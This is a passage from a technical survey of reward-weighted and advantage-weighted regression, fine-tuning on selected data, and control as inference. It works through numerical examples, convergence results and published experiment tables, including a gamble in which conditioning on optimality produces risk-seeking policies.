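| 1 | 0.359 | 0.513 | 0.128 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.620 | 0.378 | 0.87 |
| 20 | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.945 | 0.99 |

C overtakes B in the eighth round and eventually takes all the probability.

Since rⁿ = exp(n log r), the result of n rounds is also a tilted distribution, with log r as the reward and β = 1/n. Twenty rounds reach the optimum of

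E_q[log r(x)] − (1/20) KL(q||p₀)

where p₀ is still the original reference model. If each round weights by exp(r/β) instead, the exponents add up, and n rounds give the tilted distribution at β/n. Ten rounds at β = 1 take the running example to (0.003, 0.402, 0.595), exactly where a single tilt at β = 0.1 would take it.

After any finite number of rounds n, the policy is still a posterior. It is the original reference model p₀ conditioned on n independent successes of the same answer, and the number of rounds plays the role of the temperature. The policy approaches the maximizer only because the reference model changes each round. If the developer weighted against p₀ every time, the first round would reach the posterior and later rounds would leave it there. Instead, each round uses the last posterior as its prior and counts the same reward again, so the evidence grows without limit. The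 same would happen in RLHF if a developer replaced the reference model with the trained one after every run.

Pass-or-fail rewards are an exception. With exact conditioning, the first round removes every failing answer and so maximizes expected reward. Later rounds change nothing because all the remaining answers have a reward of 1. STaR, which fine-tunes a language model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer, uses rewards of this kind. If a model trained this way keeps losing variety on the same problems after the first round, the cause must be finite samples or imperfect fitting.

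Graded rewards provide no such stopping point. *SIFR* (2026) studies rectified-flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming noise, and reports that iterative reward-weighted fine-tuning fails in practice. This is partly because repeated tilting concentrates probability near the reward's maximizers, and partly because positive weights never directly push the model away from poor samples. The second problem can arise only when the fit is imperfect, since an exact fit automatically lowers the probability of poor samples. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) also warns of mode collapse, based on a theorem that assumes a perfect fit in every round.

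### Decisions with several steps

When actions have later consequences, the weight has to include future rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the old policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the old policy's actions. In each state, the weighted fit chooses the new policy π to maximize

Σₐ π_old(a|s) Q(s, a) log π(a|s)

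The best choice is proportional to the weights π_old(a|s) Q(s, a), and these sum to V(s). So

π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) Q(s, a) / V(s)

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula for positive rewards. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) points out that the formula is Bayes' rule when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. Q is then the probability of success given the action, and V is the probability of success before the action is known. Brun and Sun add that with more general rewards, the new policy is no longer a conditional distribution. But if rewards are discounted and lie between 0 and 1, the Bayesian reading still works when we pick a future time step at random, with probability proportional to its discount factor, and treat the reward at that step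 as the probability of success.

Because Q is calculated with the old policy making all the later decisions, one round can make the best first move less likely. Suppose that opening L always earns 0.5, while opening R leads to a second choice between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. The old policy picks each opening half the time and makes the right second choice 20% of the time. L is worth 0.5 and R only 0.2, so one round lowers the probability of R from 50% to 29%, although R followed by the right choice is the best plan. The same round eliminates the wrong second choice, so R is now worth 1, and the expected reward still rises from 0.35 to 0.64. The probability of R rises to 44% in the second round and 62% in the third, and exceeds 99% after ten.

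If each action has a predictable result and the reward comes at the end, updating each step gives the same distribution as weighting whole outputs. Each Q(s, a) equals the V of the next state, so multiplying the updates along an output cancels everything except the final reward and the first V. The formula p₀(x) r(x)ⁿ therefore applies to a language model whether we treat a text as a single action or as a series of tokens. In a random environment, the two distributions can differ because the new policy can copy the actions that led to success but can't control the chance events that contributed to it.

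### Convergence to the maximizer

Štrupl and colleagues prove that reward-weighted regression converges to the optimum, provided that every reward is positive, future rewards are discounted, and the initial policy gives every action some probability. They also assume exact values of Q and a policy that can represent any distribution. Their result is stronger than showing that the policy never gets worse, since such a policy could still level off below the optimum. The initial probabilities matter because the update only multiplies them, so an action that starts at zero stays there.

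In the proof, the values converge because they rise every round and have an upper limit. Once Q has nearly settled, each round shrinks the probability of any clearly inferior action, relative to the best ones, by at least a constant factor. In the limit, the policy chooses only actions that maximize its own Q, and any such policy is optimal. The theorem does not determine how the policy divides its probability among tied actions.

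With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall from the optimal value eventually shrinks geometrically. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the shortfall roughly halves each round once the policy is close to optimal. Convergence can be much slower when actions form a continuum. If each action a between 0 and 1 has reward 1 + a and the policy starts out uniform, the shortfall after n rounds is about 2/n, because there are always actions almost as good as the best.

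Štrupl and colleagues do not say how many rounds must pass before the geometric rate applies, but Brun and Sun give explicit upper bounds on the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the optimum. In a one-step problem, the bound grows as log(1/ε). For the running example with ε = 0.01, the bound is 34 rounds, and the actual number is 21. For discounted problems with many steps, the bound grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent may be arbitrarily large. This bound covers the worst case, so typical problems may need far fewer rounds. Brun and Sun also allow some rewards to be zero and some actions to be missing from the initial policy. The limit is then the best policy that uses only the actions present at the start.

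The theorem does not cover nonlinear transformations of the reward like the one Peters and Schaal used. Štrupl and colleagues show that these can change which policy is optimal when rewards are random. For example, weighting by 3ʳ favours an action that yields a reward of 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise over one that always yields 1, even though the first has a lower expected reward.

### Why adding a constant slows it down

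Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that in a one-step problem, the relative gain in expected reward from a single round equals the variance of the rewards under the old policy divided by the square of their mean. In the running example, this is 0.0859/0.1521, or 0.56, which is the rise from 0.39 to 0.61. The χ²-divergence of the new policy from the old one has the same value, and no other policy within that divergence has a higher expected reward. One round of conditioning therefore also solves a constrained maximization problem. For problems with several steps, Russo proves a similar result for a first-order estimate of the improvement.

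Each round raises the success rate only slightly when all actions succeed about equally often. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the policy starts by choosing each half the time. One round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. Putting 99% of the probability on the better option would take 230 rounds.

Adding a constant to every reward causes the same problem, because it raises the mean without changing the variance. Adding 1 in the running example changes the rewards to 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0. C is still the best answer, but one round now moves the policy only to (0.604, 0.324, 0.072). Raising C's probability to 0.945 takes about 42 rounds instead of 20, or about 243 if the constant is 10. When halved, the rewards after adding 1 can be read as success probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Even the worst answer usually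 succeeds, so success is weak evidence about which answer produced it.

This is a problem because adding a constant is the obvious way to make negative rewards positive. Štrupl and colleagues note that Dayan and Hinton had already observed the slowdown. Exponential weights avoid the slowdown because an added constant cancels out. Later methods apply these weights to advantages. Multiplying the rewards by a constant does change the weights, because it has the same effect as changing β.

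### Neural networks and incomplete fitting

A neural network shares its parameters across states, so it usually can't match the weighted distribution in every state at once. In this case, Štrupl and colleagues expect a local optimum at best. For instance, a Gaussian policy that starts near a small peak in the reward may draw almost all its samples from that peak, keep refitting to it, and miss a higher peak elsewhere.

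Training also normally stops before the fit is complete. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that takes S gradient steps on reward-weighted samples before drawing new ones. The algorithm is the ordinary policy gradient when S = 1. When S is large, it approaches reward-weighted regression, and each stage reduces the forward KL divergence from the reweighted distribution to the policy. They prove that, for every fixed S, the algorithm converges to the best action in a one-step problem with a softmax policy, positive rewards, a single best action, unlimited samples and a small enough learning rate.

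The ordinary policy gradient and reward-weighted regression thus converge to the same policy here, but the policy gradient can take far longer. If the best of K actions starts with a small probability x, the policy gradient needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 1/x^(K−1). With S proportional to 1/x, the number grows no faster than (1/x) log(1/x). The running example shows why. A full round of reward-weighted regression always raises C's probability relative to B's, and the first round lowers B's lead from 5:1 to 4:1. The policy gradient initially widens that lead because B is more common, as it also does when B and C earn equal rewards.

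Wang and colleagues ran simulations with K = 10 and K = 100 actions. The best action had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1/K, and the second-best had a reward of 0.7. The policy gradient settled on the second-best action and stalled for a long time at an expected reward of about 0.7. With 512 steps per batch, the policy came close to the optimum. They did not test this on language models, where samples are limited and a network has to generalize across prompts.

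## Advantage-weighted regression: a supervised form of policy improvement

Reward-weighted regression discards each batch of data after one fit, which is wasteful when the data come from a robot, and it works poorly with neural networks. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced an algorithm that reuses old data and weights each action by the exponential of its advantage over the policy's average return from the same state.

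In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy and adds the results to a replay buffer, a store of recent data. It then fits two functions by ordinary supervised learning. First, it fits a value function V(s) to the returns in the buffer, where a return R is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed an action. Then it fits a new policy to the buffer's actions by maximum likelihood, weighting each action by exp((R − V(s))/β).

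### From a KL limit to a weighted regression

Let μ be the policy that collected the data, and let Q(s, a) and V(s) be its values, defined as for reward-weighted regression. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The derivation starts from the improvement of a new policy π over μ:

J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[sum of discounted advantages A(s, a)]

where J is a policy's expected return. On average, each advantage equals a reward plus the change in V from one state to the next. Adding these up along a trajectory cancels every V except the first, leaving the return of π minus the value that μ would have had from the start.

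The average runs over the states that π would visit, which nobody knows before running π. Peng and colleagues use the states that μ visited instead, and keep π close to μ so that the substitution stays accurate:

maximize E_{s∼μ} E_{a∼π}[A(s, a)], subject to E_{s∼μ}[KL(π(·|s) || μ(·|s))] ≤ ε

A Lagrange multiplier β turns the limit into a penalty. Each state then has its own KL-regularized objective, with the advantage as the reward and μ as the reference model, so the optimum is a tilted distribution:

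π\*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

A neural network has to approximate π\* in all states at once. Peng and colleagues choose the network with the smallest forward KL divergence, KL(π\*||π), averaged over states. Only the term −E_{π\*}[log π(a|s)] depends on the network, and an average over π\* is the same as an average over μ with weights exp(A/β)/Z(s). After dropping Z(s), training maximizes

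E_{(s,a)∼μ}[exp(A(s, a)/β) log π(a|s)]

which is a weighted regression on recorded actions. Unlike RLHF with its reverse KL, this fit needs no fresh samples from the policy, and it makes a different compromise. If π\* steers a robot past an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a Gaussian policy fitted by forward KL will aim between the two, at the obstacle.

### Which approximations break the equality

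In a one-step problem with exact advantages and an unrestricted policy, the regression gives exactly the posterior. The advantages in the running example are −0.19, 0.41 and 0.61. At β = 0.1, the fitted policy is (0.003, 0.402, 0.595), which is the same tilted distribution as before.

Drawing states from old data and dropping Z(s) change how much each state counts in the fit but leave π\* the same, so they make no difference to a policy that can match π\* in every state. For a limited network, dropping Z(s) gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters more, because Z(s) is the average of exp(A/β) under μ and grows with the spread of the advantages. Drawing states from old data also makes π\* only an approximate solution to the original maximization problem. It still improves on μ, since its average advantage is at least zero in every state, but another policy within the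 same KL limit may improve more.

Peng and colleagues also fix β at 0.05 instead of adjusting it to keep the KL divergence within a chosen limit ε. Each target is still a tilted distribution, but its KL divergence can exceed ε.

Clipping the weights changes the target. Peng and colleagues cap them at 20 to prevent occasional huge weights from destabilizing training. At β = 0.05, an action reaches the cap once its advantage exceeds 0.15. The exact tilt of the running example at this β is (about 0, 0.084, 0.916). With the cap, it is (0.003, 0.831, 0.166), because B and C both reach the cap and get the same weight. The result is close to the filtered model for a test that B and C pass. It is still a posterior, since a capped weight divided by 20 is a valid probability of success, but under a different definition of success.

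The formula for π\* uses the average return after an action, but the buffer usually contains only one attempt from a given state. Peng and colleagues estimate the advantage from that single return and acknowledge that putting it in the exponent biases the weight. Over many attempts, an action's weight averages E[exp(R/β)] instead of exp(E[R]/β), which favours actions with variable returns. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the average weight before clipping is too large by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4.

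This is a bias relative to the constrained maximizer, but the single return is the correct choice for conditioning on success. If an attempt with return R succeeds with probability proportional to exp(R/β), then E[exp(R/β)] is proportional to the probability of success given the action, and the weighted fit is exactly the posterior over actions given success.

Exact advantages and single returns can move the policy in opposite directions. In the earlier problem, opening L always earns 0.5, while opening R earns 1 or 0, depending on a second choice that the old policy gets right 20% of the time. At β = 0.1 and without a cap on the weights, exact advantages lower the probability of R from 50% to 5%, because R earns only 0.2 on average. Single returns raise it to 97%, because the rare successes after R have very large weights. Here the posterior is the better policy, since the same update also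 corrects the second choice. If chance had decided the second step, the same weights would still have favoured R, even though it would earn less on average than L.

The actual algorithm lies between these cases. It caps the weights and estimates returns with TD(λ), which blends the rewards observed after an action with the value function's predictions for later states.

### Why subtracting the value matters across states

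Without the value function, the weight would be

exp(R/β) = exp(V(s)/β) × exp((R − V(s))/β)

The first factor is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when an unrestricted policy normalizes its probabilities in that state. With a shared network, however, it determines how much each state influences training. At β = 0.05, a state whose value is 1 higher than another's would count exp(20), or about 485 million, times as much. The network would learn how to act in high-value states but almost nothing about how to recover from low-value ones.

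The cap makes the subtraction necessary even within a state. In the running example at β = 0.05, the weights without the subtraction are about 55, 8.9 million and 485 million. The cap reduces all three to 20, so the fit reproduces the old policy.

### Which prior the update starts from

Peng and colleagues' buffer holds the 50,000 most recent steps, and each round adds about 2,000, so it contains data from roughly 25 policies. In a given state, μ is the mixture

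μ(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s)

where wᵢ is the share of policy πᵢ in the buffer and dᵢ(s) is how often that policy visits the state. The prior is therefore the average behaviour of recent policies, dominated in each state by those that often reached it. The fitted value function is an average over the same policies.

This prior changes more slowly than the one in reward-weighted regression, which is always the latest policy. The reference model in RLHF normally stays frozen. In the running example, two rounds of exponential weighting at β = 1 raise the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.088 with a frozen prior, 0.115 with a buffer that keeps both batches in equal shares, and 0.139 with only the latest batch.

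If the algorithm trains only on a fixed dataset, μ never changes. The target is then a single tilt of the recorded behaviour, however long training lasts, so unlike repeated reward-weighted regression, training does not approach the maximizer.

### Experiments

Peng and colleagues tested the algorithm on standard simulated control tasks, mostly teaching jointed bodies to run or hop. They compared it with reward-weighted regression, with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a Q function from old data. These are some of the final returns, averaged over five training runs:

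| Task | PPO | SAC | Reward-weighted | Advantage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,161 | 5,909 | 181 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,920 | 9,297 | 1,400 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 1,391 | 2,769 | 605 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 695 | 8,048 | 509 | 4,996 |
| Walker2d | 2,617 | 5,805 | 406 | 5,813 |
| LunarLander | 121 | not applicable | 185 | 229 |

Advantage-weighted regression beat PPO on every task. Its final performance was usually close to SAC's, but it needed more data than SAC and did much worse on the humanoid task. Reward-weighted regression did badly on every task with continuous actions.

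The two regression methods differ in several ways, so Peng and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Performance fell most when they trained only on the latest policy's data or left out the value function. Replacing TD(λ) with plain returns gave somewhat worse results, though they were still competitive on some tasks. They also varied the buffer size from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers made training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but slower, as one would expect if the buffer is the prior.

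In a harder test, simulated characters had to imitate motion-capture recordings, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. For a humanoid doing a cartwheel, reward-weighted regression scored 0.03, PPO 0.76 and advantage-weighted regression 0.78. For a spin kick, the scores were 0.05, 0.70 and 0.77. But reward-weighted regression matched PPO on all three of a dog's movements, which Peng and colleagues suggest were less acrobatic. On trotting, all three methods scored 0.86. The changes are therefore not essential for every task.

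The experiments on learning from fixed data used a million steps per task, recorded from a policy trained with SAC. Advantage-weighted regression matched or exceeded that policy without collecting new data, and did about as well as two more complicated algorithms designed for this setting. Standard Q-learning methods often did worse than copying the recorded actions. They rely on value estimates for actions that the data may not contain, and they can't correct an overestimate without new experience. Advantage-weighted regression trains the policy only on recorded actions.

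### Relatives

Several algorithms tilt a distribution over actions exponentially and then fit a policy to the result by weighted maximum likelihood, which is a forward KL projection. They differ mainly in their prior and in the evidence they use to judge actions:

| Method | Prior | Evidence about an action |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy policy search | Latest policy | Reward plus the change in a linear value function |
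| Maximum a posteriori policy optimization | Latest policy | Learned Q function of the latest policy |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Mixture of past policies | Returns recorded in the buffer |
| AWAC | All data so far | Learned Q function of the current policy |
| Implicit Q-learning | Fixed dataset | Learned Q function of a better policy supported by the data |

Relative entropy policy search (2010) must minimize a complicated dual function to find its value function, whereas Peng and colleagues use simple regression. Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (2018) is the deep-learning successor to relative entropy policy search and also penalizes large changes in the policy.

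When the buffer is old, recorded returns can underrate a good action, because the early policy that took it may have followed it with bad ones. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) instead learns a Q function for the current policy by bootstrapping, which means training the estimate for one state on the reward plus the estimate for the next. In the paper's HalfCheetah test, with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories, advantage-weighted regression learned about ten times more slowly than methods that bootstrap from old data.

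AWAC keeps the weighted regression because it holds the policy close to the data without a separate model of μ. Other methods for fixed data fitted such a model, and Nair and colleagues found that it became less accurate as new experience arrived. The constraint then became too conservative, and the policies improved slowly.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) redefines V by fitting it with expectile regression, which weights squared errors by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below it. At τ = 0.5, V is the average Q over the dataset's actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among them. The method then fits Q to the reward plus V of the next state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents advantage-weighted regression as the final step, which extracts the policy.

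This addresses the weakness of exact advantages in the two-opening problem. With τ = 0.5, the second choice is worth 0.2, so R looks worse than L. It is worth 0.37 at τ = 0.7, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives as the typical setting, and 0.69 at τ = 0.9, which makes R the better opening. Single returns can't separate the effects of later choices from those of chance, but the expectile gives credit for better later choices while Q still averages over chance events.

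The policy in the last step is still a tilted version of the dataset's behaviour, even if V is close to optimal. The temperature determines where the policy falls between copying the dataset and always choosing the action with the highest Q, as *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains.

### Supervised fine-tuning on selected data

The simplest weights are 1 for examples worth keeping and 0 for the rest. Training on the kept examples is then supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to teach a language model from demonstrations. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. Since z ≥ 1 + log z for any positive z,

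E_π[r(x)] = E_{p₀}[r(x) π(x)/p₀(x)] ≥ E_{p₀}[r(x) (1 + log(π(x)/p₀(x)))]

where p₀ produced the data and r(x) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On the right, only the log-probability of the successful examples depends on π, so raising the bound means fine-tuning on the successes.

The two sides are equal when π is the reference model, and they diverge as training moves π away from it. If B and C pass in the running example, both sides start at 0.30. The bound reaches its maximum of 0.66 at the filtered model, whose expected reward is 1. Fine-tuning on successes therefore moves the model toward the posterior, which is a policy that maximizes expected reward here but not when success is random.

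In Qin and Springenberg's example, pulling the left arm of a slot machine succeeds half the time and pulling the right arm always succeeds. The data contain equal numbers of left and right pulls, so two thirds of the successes come from the right arm. A policy fine-tuned on those successes therefore pulls the right arm two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, whereas always pulling it would earn 1.

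Their remedy, importance-weighted fine-tuning, multiplies each successful example's weight by q(x)/p₀(x), where q is a slightly older copy of the policy in training. The weighted examples then resemble successes drawn from q, so the method in effect repeats reward-weighted regression without new data. If each stage fitted its target exactly, the right arm's probability would rise from 2/3 to 4/5 and then 8/9. In their experiment, the policy ended up always pulling the right arm. Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures. The information comes from p₀, which gives the right arm half of all pulls. Since that arm accounts for two thirds of the successes, it must succeed more often.

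When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 selected reasoning traces, adding the weights raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 56.7% to 66.7%, or three more of the 30 problems, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Scores rose from 60.6% to 64.1% on graduate-level science questions and from 94.4% to 94.8% on MATH500.

The bound explains these gains less well than it explains the slot machine. A different model had generated the traces, and its probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting Qwen model as p₀. The weights are therefore larger for traces that training has already made more likely, whether or not those traces solve problems in a better way.

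In simulated control, they could estimate p₀ by imitating all the data. They kept the best 10% of trajectories and tested ordinary fine-tuning, a version that samples better trajectories more often, and a version that adds importance weights:

| Data | Ordinary | Quality-sampled | Importance-weighted | AWAC | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed quality | 35.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
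| Hopper, mixed quality | 79.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d, mixed quality | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 27.0 | 73.9 |
| Ant in a maze | 59.7 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 56.7 | 86.7 |

Importance weighting helped most on Walker2d. On expert data, the three versions were nearly equal. Qin and Springenberg write that quality sampling beat plain imitation of the best 10% on every task, but in their results it was behind on four of the seven. Implicit Q-learning's large lead in the maze may come from its ability to combine good parts of different attempts, which selecting whole trajectories can't do. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used importance-weighted fine-tuning as a baseline and found that the baseline trained similarly to the paper's own method but ended with lower performance.

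Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the gradient instead of a bound. They rewrite the fine-tuning gradient as a policy gradient in which only an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward, equal to 1/π(x). Answers with low probability under the model therefore produce very large updates. Wu and colleagues cancel the 1/π(x) factor by multiplying the loss by π(x), treated as a constant in each update, and call the result dynamic fine-tuning. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation of the gradient.

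Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes the average log-probability of the demonstrations, and its optimum copies their distribution. With the extra factor, the gradient becomes that of the average probability, and the optimum puts all the probability on the most common answer. If the demonstrations followed the reference probabilities in the running example, ordinary fine-tuning would learn (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), while the version with the extra factor would always produce A. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) analyses this change within reward-weighted regression. It proves that dynamic fine-tuning has a tighter bound on the reinforcement learning objective than ordinary fine-tuning, but finds dynamic fine-tuning unstable on some tasks.

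Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6% with their method, dynamic fine-tuning. They also sampled four answers per question from the base model and kept the correct ones, about 140,000. Training on these answers gave 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 35.4% with dynamic fine-tuning. GRPO, with online sampling, reached 32.0%.

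The derivation explains only part of this success. It calls for multiplying the loss by the probability of the whole answer, but doing so left accuracy at 15.8%, because these probabilities are so small that training barely changes the model. The successful version multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability. It may help partly by sharpening the model's output, since Wu and colleagues sampled every answer at temperature 1. Their method scored 68.2% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, close to the 69.0% that Karan and Du got by sampling at a low temperature from the same model without further training.

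Weighting by the model's confidence also makes new facts hard to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) recover a reward from ordinary fine-tuning without changing its loss. They prove that this fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour, so a fine-tuned model implicitly contains a reward for every token. Reinforcement learning with the recovered rewards improved on the fine-tuned models in instruction-following tests. This result is more informative than the existence of such a reward, which the inversion behind DPO already guarantees.

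## Control in a world with chance: a gamble worked through

When an outcome depends on chance as well as on the policy, conditioning on success can produce a different distribution from maximizing reward with a KL penalty. At low temperatures, the two distributions can put the most probability on opposite actions.

### The chain and its messages

Levine represents a control problem as a chain of time steps. At each step t there is a state sₜ, an action aₜ and an optimality variable Oₜ. The state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ), which are called the dynamics. They also fix the probability that Oₜ is true, which is exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/β) once the highest possible reward has been subtracted. Conditioning on every Oₜ being true gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

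p(s₁) × Πₜ p₀(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/β)

where p₀ is the reference policy. There are far too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the last step T, as inference in a hidden Markov model does. It computes a "message" mₜ(s, a), the probability that every step from t onwards is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s. At the last step this is exp(r(s, a)/β). At earlier steps,

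mₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β) × Σ p(s′|s, a) mₜ₊₁(s′)

mₜ(s) = Σ p₀(a|s) mₜ(s, a)

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

p(a|s, all steps optimal) = p₀(a|s) mₜ(s, a) / mₜ(s)

The optimality of earlier steps drops out because, once the state is known, it carries no further information about the action.

The messages are easier to interpret on a log scale. Let Q(s, a) = β log m(s, a) and V(s) = β log m(s). These are "soft" versions of the value functions in the previous sections. V(s) is close to the highest Q(s, a) in state s when β is small, and close to the reference policy's average Q(s, a) when β is large.

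### When each action has one result

If the dynamics are deterministic, the sum over next states has a single term, and

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

In this case, a trajectory's probability under a policy is the product of its action probabilities. The one-step proof for RLHF therefore applies with trajectories in place of texts, and the posterior is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. If the reference policy is uniform, as Levine assumes, this is the maximum-entropy optimum.

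In the earlier problem with two openings, the posterior at β = 0.1 assigns 97% probability to R, the opening that leads to a second choice. This is sensible because the posterior also assigns almost all the probability after R to the right second choice, so its expected reward is 0.98.

If the second step is a matter of luck, the same calculation goes wrong. The log-scale recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)]

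whereas a KL-regularized maximizer uses

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The first formula is dominated by the best outcomes. Levine describes the result as risk-seeking behaviour.

### The gamble

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The reference policy assigns probability 0.5 to each action, and β = 0.1.

The safe action's message is exp(6), or about 403, and the gamble's is 0.3 × exp(10) + 0.7, or about 6,609. Conditioning on optimality therefore gives the gamble a probability of 6,609/(6,609 + 403), about 94%. The KL-regularized maximizer averages the reward before exponentiating, so the gamble's weight is only exp(0.3 × 10) = exp(3), or about 20, and its probability is about 5%.

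| Policy | Value of the gamble in the calculation | Chance of gambling | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | not used | 50% | 0.45 |
| Conditioned on optimality | 0.88 | 94% | 0.32 |
| KL-regularized maximizer | 0.30 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Plain maximizer | 0.30 | 0% | 0.60 |

The conditioned policy earns less than the reference policy, so conditioning has made matters worse than leaving the policy alone.

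The posterior covers the world's events as well as the agent's actions. Given that the agent gambles and the outcome is optimal, the gamble has won with probability 0.9999. The average reward under the posterior is therefore 0.98. But the agent can adopt only the posterior's action probabilities, and the real gamble still wins 30% of the time.

Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty of β times a KL divergence that measures how far it shifts them. Raising the chance of winning from 0.3 to 1 incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.3), or 0.12, which leaves the gamble worth 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, the value in the table.

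With this KL coefficient, the conditioned policy would choose the gamble more often than the certain reward of 0.6 as long as the gamble won more than about 1.8% of the time. The size of the loss also hardly affects its choice. If losing gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, the policy would still gamble with probability 94%, although the gamble's expected reward would be about −70.

Lowering β moves the two policies in opposite directions:

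| β | Conditioned on optimality | KL-regularized maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Without chance, a small β turns the posterior into the plain maximizer's policy, but here it produces a policy that always gambles, which no maximizer of expected reward would choose. Each policy is optimal for its own objective, so better training would not remove the difference.

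### The exponential is at fault

Conditioning on success can favour the safe action over the gamble. The rewards in this example lie between 0 and 1, so they can serve as probabilities of success. The safe action then succeeds with probability 0.6 and the gamble with probability 0.3, so conditioning gives the gamble a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. This raises expected reward from 0.45 to 0.50.

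This posterior also changes the dynamics, since a gamble that succeeded must have won. An action's weight is its average probability of success. If that probability is the reward itself, the average is the expected reward, and the better action gains weight. If it is exp(r/β), the average depends on the whole distribution of rewards, and the reversal happens because the exponential lets a rare large reward outweigh everything else.

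So the answer also depends on how the modeller represents chance. If the reward function assigns the risky action the gamble's average reward of 0.3, the model no longer contains any chance, and conditioning gives that action a probability of 5%, just as the maximizer does. If winning and losing are separate states with rewards of 1 and 0, conditioning gives it a probability of 94%.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, treat the exponential as an attitude to risk. They define the value of a policy as

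(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward and λ plays the part of 1/β. A positive λ favours risk, and as λ approaches zero the expression becomes ordinary expected reward. In the standard control-as-inference model, one number therefore does two jobs: it determines how strongly the policy favours better actions and how much it likes risk. A developer who lowers β to get a more decisive policy also gets a more reckless one.

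Using the reward as the probability only partly removes the gamble. The policy still gambles a third of the time, and eliminating this takes repeated rounds, as in reward-weighted regression. Also, without the exponential, conditioning on success at every step would no longer score a trajectory by its total reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues mention an alternative, an extra variable that selects among the rewards, but they prefer to keep the exponential and take λ towards zero.

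### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair keeps the exponential but forbids the inference to change the world. It looks for the distribution closest to the posterior, in reverse KL, among those of the form

q(trajectory) = p(s₁) × Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

The initial state and the dynamics are the true ones, and only the policy π can vary. In the KL divergence from q to the posterior, the true dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel. What remains to maximize is

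E_q[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/p₀(aₜ|sₜ))]

This is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, now with chance included. Its solution uses E[V(s′)] in the recursion and gives the gamble its 5%.

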